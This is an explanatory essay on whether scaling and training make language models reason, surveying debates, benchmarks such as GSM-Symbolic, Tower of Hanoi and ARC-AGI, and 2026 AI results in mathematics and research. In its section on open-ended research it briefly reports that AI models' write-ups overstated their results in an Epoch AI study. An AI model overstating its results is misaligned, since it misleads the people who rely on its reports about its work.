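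Whether one success in a million attempts shows an ability depends on how often random guessing would succeed. A model that finds a six-digit code once in a million attempts is doing no better than guessing, so its success is no evidence of ability. If a model writes a correct 1,000-token proof equally rarely, it is doing far better than chance and must already have most of what the proof requires. It therefore makes sense to say that reinforcement learning elicits the proof, but not the code.

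A model can have most of what a proof requires without being able to produce it. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a million attempts by a model with 8 billion parameters use 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Someone also has to find the one correct answer. A proof checker can do that automatically, but a correct medical diagnosis or business plan would be hard to pick out from 999,999 wrong ones. For most users, training that cuts the number of attempts from a million to two therefore gives the model an ability it didn't have.

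Whether an ability was elicited or created therefore depends on the number of attempts and whether anyone can check them. Reporting how much the chance of success rose is often more informative. A rise from one in a million to one in two is a 500,000-fold increase. For a particular solution of 1,000 tokens, the total penalty must fall by 13.1 nats to produce that increase, an average of only 0.013 nats per token.

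## Whether scaling produces reasoning

People disagree about whether a model reasons even when it clearly gets better at finding proofs. Part of the disagreement is factual, but much of it comes from different definitions of reasoning, so a result that settles the question under one definition may be irrelevant under another.

### Three standards

Most arguments about reasoning in language models rely on one of these standards:

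- New problems: a model reasons if it solves problems it has never seen that take several steps, each depending on earlier ones.
- General procedure: a model reasons if it applies the same valid method whatever the names, numbers or wording of the problem.
- Efficient learning: a model is intelligent to the extent that it picks up new skills from little data.

The standard of efficient learning comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from earlier ones. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and end up equally strong, the one who needed a thousand games is more intelligent by this measure than the one who needed ten million.

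A pocket calculator applies a general procedure to add any two numbers that fit on its display, but it never learns. A child may learn a card game in ten minutes and still sometimes break a rule.

### Whether good prediction requires understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known argument that prediction leads to reasoning. In 2023 he asked people to imagine a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit. His argument can be set out as follows:

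1. People write about things that happen, so the next word depends on those things.
2. To predict the next word as well as possible, a model has to represent whatever determines it. In the novel, this means working out who committed the crime.
3. So as a model's loss falls, its understanding improves.

The second step is plausible for a perfect predictor, but a real model can do fairly well by simpler means, such as guessing that the least likely suspect did it. The difference would barely affect the average loss. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, raising the probability of the culprit's name from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by (ln 9)/100,000, or about 0.00002.

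Pachocki defends a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and his main evidence is that models with a low enough loss began to produce new mathematics. He therefore judges models by whether they solve new problems. Sutskever has since put more weight on efficient learning. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

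*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning can emerge in models trained only to predict the next token, if the training data has the structure of a de Bruijn graph. Each point in such a graph is a short sequence, and links join sequences that overlap. A model that learns the links can combine familiar short sequences into long ones that never appeared in its training data. If natural text has enough of this structure, learning to predict it could produce reasoning, but that reasoning would depend partly on the structure of the text, not only on how low the loss gets.

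### Whether models only match patterns

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well only near their training data. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he described a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even numbers. Every example ended in 0, so the network learned to write 0 in the last place. Given 1111, it answered 1110. People who see the same examples usually conclude that the output equals the input and apply that rule to odd numbers too.

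Marcus judges models by whether they apply a general procedure. Training on odd numbers would fix this network, but he would say that it only widens the range of inputs the network handles correctly. On this view, scaling produces models that fail less often because fewer questions fall outside their training data. He recommends combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

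Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper on emergence by Krakauer and colleagues, tests the same standard with puzzles. If "abc" changes to "abd", "ijk" should change to "ijl". In 2024 Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models such puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, but the models did worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, and that GPT-4 did well when it could run code.

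Mitchell later studied how models reach correct answers. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models to solve grid puzzles and state the rule behind each answer. When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. However, a model's account of its method can be wrong, as Claude's explanation of its own addition showed.

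### Whether text prediction is the wrong objective

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the world. He has compared the data used to train a language model with what a four-year-old child has seen. In about 16,000 waking hours, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves, at 2 megabytes a second. The text used to train a large model contains roughly as much data and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

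LeCun also objects to making models predict every detail. Nobody can predict how each leaf will move in a video of a street, but people can often predict where a car will go. He wants models to predict abstract features like the car's path and to plan with them. He seems to judge models mostly by how efficiently they learn, since he points to how quickly children and animals learn to deal with physical objects.

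Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a different objection in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say but gets no feedback from the world on whether that was right. Without a goal, he said, nothing makes one response better than another. He would judge a system by whether it keeps learning from the results of its own actions.

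Sutton's objection applies most clearly to base models. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers are checked gives a model both a goal and a signal of success, although its parameters usually stop changing once developers release it. The objection to the training objective could also hold for a model that solves hard problems in mathematics, because that model might still need far more data than a child to learn how to stack blocks.

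### School problems with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether language models apply a general procedure to mathematics problems. They turned 100 school problems into templates and used a program to produce 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores varied from version to version and usually fell when the numbers changed.

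Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%, though OpenAI's o1-preview dropped by only 17.5 points. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

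*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reuses the same 100 problems. Irrelevant context still had an effect, but only GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model on this test, collapsed. Stronger models handled most changes of format and wording. The 2024 result therefore described the models of the time and not a permanent limit of language models.

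Harder changes to test problems still cause errors. *GSM-SEM* (2026) points out that new names and numbers leave a problem's meaning almost unchanged. Accuracy fell further when its variants also altered the meaning. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that leading models also lose accuracy on altered versions of olympiad-style problems.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses a precise form of the test. It takes problems that a model always solves in their original wording and measures the model's accuracy on seven kinds of altered version. The model's success counts as "robust" if the largest drop in accuracy is at most 10 percentage points, and as "spurious" if it is 25 points or more.

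Using the largest of seven drops makes this a strict test. Suppose a model answers each version correctly 90% of the time, and a researcher samples eight answers per version. The chance that at least one of the seven versions gets six or fewer correct answers is about 76%, so the model would usually be labeled "spurious" even though the wording made no difference. Large samples avoid this problem.

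It can also be unclear what the general procedure should be. When someone says "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn", most people infer that they won't be paid if they don't mow it, an inference that formal logic doesn't allow. According to *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), reasoning models are nearly perfect when everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but agree with people much less when the two differ. In some of those disagreements, the models' answers might be correct by the rules of formal logic.

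### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Another Apple team (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) avoided the question of wording by using puzzles whose difficulty it could adjust. *The Illusion of Thinking* compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, using four puzzles and collecting 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, and both scored close to zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

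Near that point, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general reasoning abilities beyond a certain complexity. Marcus saw the results as support for his long-standing argument.

Both models in each pair of the comparison shared a base model, so scaling up pretraining can't explain why the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. That advantage came from post-training and longer answers.

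Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the design of the experiments caused many of the failures. One objection was that long solutions don't fit in the space available. At about ten tokens per move, the lists of moves have these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
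| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The main models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which is too few to list the moves for 15 disks, but the limit can't explain failures at eight. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop early because they expect the list to be too long. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40, long before the end.

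Later experiments found that models sometimes fail because they give up early and sometimes because they lack the ability. In *Lost in Context* (2026), giving up accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so it never had to write a long list. It still struggled once the puzzle had about eight disks.

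Lawsen's objection to another of the puzzles, River Crossing, was correct. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original study marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases. They note that models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings to solve.

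Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This version is easy because the boat can carry two complete pairs, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back to fetch the next, and after 197 crossings everyone is on the other side. Gemini did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

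Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have remembered it. Shojaee and colleagues reject tools for this test because they want to know whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

The two sides use different standards. A correct program is enough if the aim is to solve the problem, but applying a procedure reliably requires the model to get every move right. Even with 99% accuracy per move, it has only an 8% chance of completing 255 moves. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact point of collapse is weak evidence about current ones.

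### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues tested Sutskever's argument more directly in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict each planet's next position accurately. They then asked whether it had also learned what causes the motion, a gravitational force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

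To find out, the researchers trained the model a little further on examples of the force on a planet. A model whose predictions already relied on Newton's laws should have learned to estimate the force quickly, but this model's estimates were poor, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense. When the researchers used a different sample of solar systems, they got a different formula.

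Similarly, Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them. Astronomers can use Kepler's description to predict where Mars will be next month, but they need Newton's laws to predict where a spacecraft will go after firing its engine.

The experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without having found the underlying cause. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because this small transformer was trained only on orbits, and nothing in that training favored a law that also covers tides and cannonballs. Training on varied text might favor a more general solution. But Vafa and colleagues also gave o3 and other reasoning models a version of the force problem in a prompt, and these models did not recover Newton's law either, although their training data surely included it.

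### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure efficient learning. In the earlier versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules rely only on basic knowledge such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object.

Progress on these puzzles has been very fast. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 competition, the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

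ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games without instructions. The player has to discover what the objects do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people playing for the first time. The best verified score on the games kept back for testing was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

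The latest scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
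| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

The July score badly understated what models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping earlier reasoning and condensing the history affected GPT-5.6. Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% without any change to the model's parameters, a large gain from elicitation.

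By Chollet's standard, these results are strong but incomplete. They show that a model can learn an unfamiliar game from less experience of that game than a person needs. But his definition also accounts for everything the model learned beforehand, and counting actions leaves out trillions of tokens of training text. A person also brings years of experience, though of a very different kind and amount. ARC Prize doesn't call GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

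The ARC results also do not show that scale was the main cause. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 87% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with a compressed open model on four graphics processors. He credits many design, training and inference choices rather than any single component. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36% on the same leaderboard. That model is smaller than the smallest GPT-2 model and scored higher than the 2025 winner, though on a different set of puzzles.

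### The mathematics of 2026

The standard of new problems now has much harder tests than school exercises. During 2026, AI settled several of the best-known open questions in mathematics and computer science:

| Problem | Posed | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proved (November) |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Disproved in three or more dimensions (by July) |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 1946 | Disproved (May) |
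| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | Refuted (October) |

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more such pairs than Paul Erdős had thought possible. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the claim that every method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each found a faster method. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

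Few people expected this so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that a person or an AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts based on loss would not have done better, because no smaller model had partly succeeded at these problems.

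These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't solve new problems that take many steps. No training text contained the proofs. But how much of the work came from search, tools or people differs from case to case.

Search alone is unlikely to explain the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with Anthropic's Fable. The conjecture is that if a function built from polynomials is reversible near every point in a particularly uniform way, it must be reversible as a whole. A mathematician can check a counterexample by calculating one determinant and finding two inputs with the same output. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

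The amount of human help varied too. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the central method without any human input. The Riemann proof was a collaboration between Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. It also followed earlier AI results. Anthropic describes an attempt in which an unreleased Claude model, drawing on decades of research by mathematicians, raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), an AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, and human experts worked through the proof.

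OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, likewise came after substantial human progress. In 2013, according to Quanta Magazine, Hou and Luo used computer simulations to find a case in which a simpler set of fluid equations might break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours, which OpenAI denies, about the origins of the proof. The earlier work makes it harder to say how far the models could have got on their own, but it doesn't show that they failed to reason, since human mathematicians build on earlier work too.

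Proof checkers make unreliable reasoning usable. Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas, and a model proves each correctly on one attempt in 1,000. Without a checker, the chance of getting them all right the first time is 1 in 10³⁰⁰. With a checker that catches every error, the model can keep each correct proof and retry the rest, so it needs about 100,000 attempts in total. Together, the model and the checker would solve a new problem, even though about 99.9% of the model's attempts were wrong.

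This example is extreme, but it shows why a correct proof doesn't establish that a model applies a general procedure reliably. Alpöge released 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and several independent checkers confirmed them. We therefore know that the published steps are valid, but not how many invalid ones the model produced along the way.

Marcus could also accept the results. He argued in 2025 that models that run code already combine neural networks with symbolic rules, as he had recommended, and a language model working with Lean fits that description. The results would be compatible with his claim about language models on their own, but would contradict the broader expectation that such systems would soon stop improving.

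We don't yet know what kind of reasoning produced the Riemann proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or an unknown connection between fields. They will have to study the proof to find out whether it contains either. A rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, may offer a comparison.

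None of this measures how efficiently the models learn. They had trained on a large part of the mathematical literature, far more than any person could read. By Chollet's definition, a mathematician who proved the same theorem after reading a few hundred papers would be more intelligent than the models, even if the models finished first.

### Work without a quick check

Models have done less well at research with vaguer questions and slower feedback. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

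*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with even less structure. Researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the paper's authors to judge the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

The time and computation each check takes may be a better explanation than the lack of an automatic check. The lack of a check can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's task had a measurable goal. A proof checker can check a lemma with little computation, so a model can fail thousands of times and keep trying. Testing a training method takes hours of computation and gives a noisy result, so the model has to choose its few experiments well. Agents in the case studies also had to decide what would make the work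 worth publishing, which takes judgement as much as reasoning. Three tasks are a small sample, and most of the models in them came before GPT-6 Astra.

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks take people. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the length at a 50% success rate rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

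*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such task lengths with data on how OpenAI and Google use models in their own work. It uses an 80% success rate and estimates the benchmark lengths from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the benchmark length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimated benchmark length was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the models reliably handled real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

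The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because the larger ones compare the best model anywhere with models that the two companies actually used. Naam also extrapolated the benchmark lengths, so part of the gap could come from how he converts index scores into hours. He suggests that benchmarks favour tasks whose results a program can mark, while real work is messier. An employee who knows the project can also finish a task in ten minutes that would take a newcomer much longer, so a short workplace task may need a lot of background knowledge.

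Naam discusses the objection that some workplace tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which could make its measured task length much shorter. But a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the measured length by a similar factor at every date, so it would not easily explain his other finding, that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could handle internally grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.
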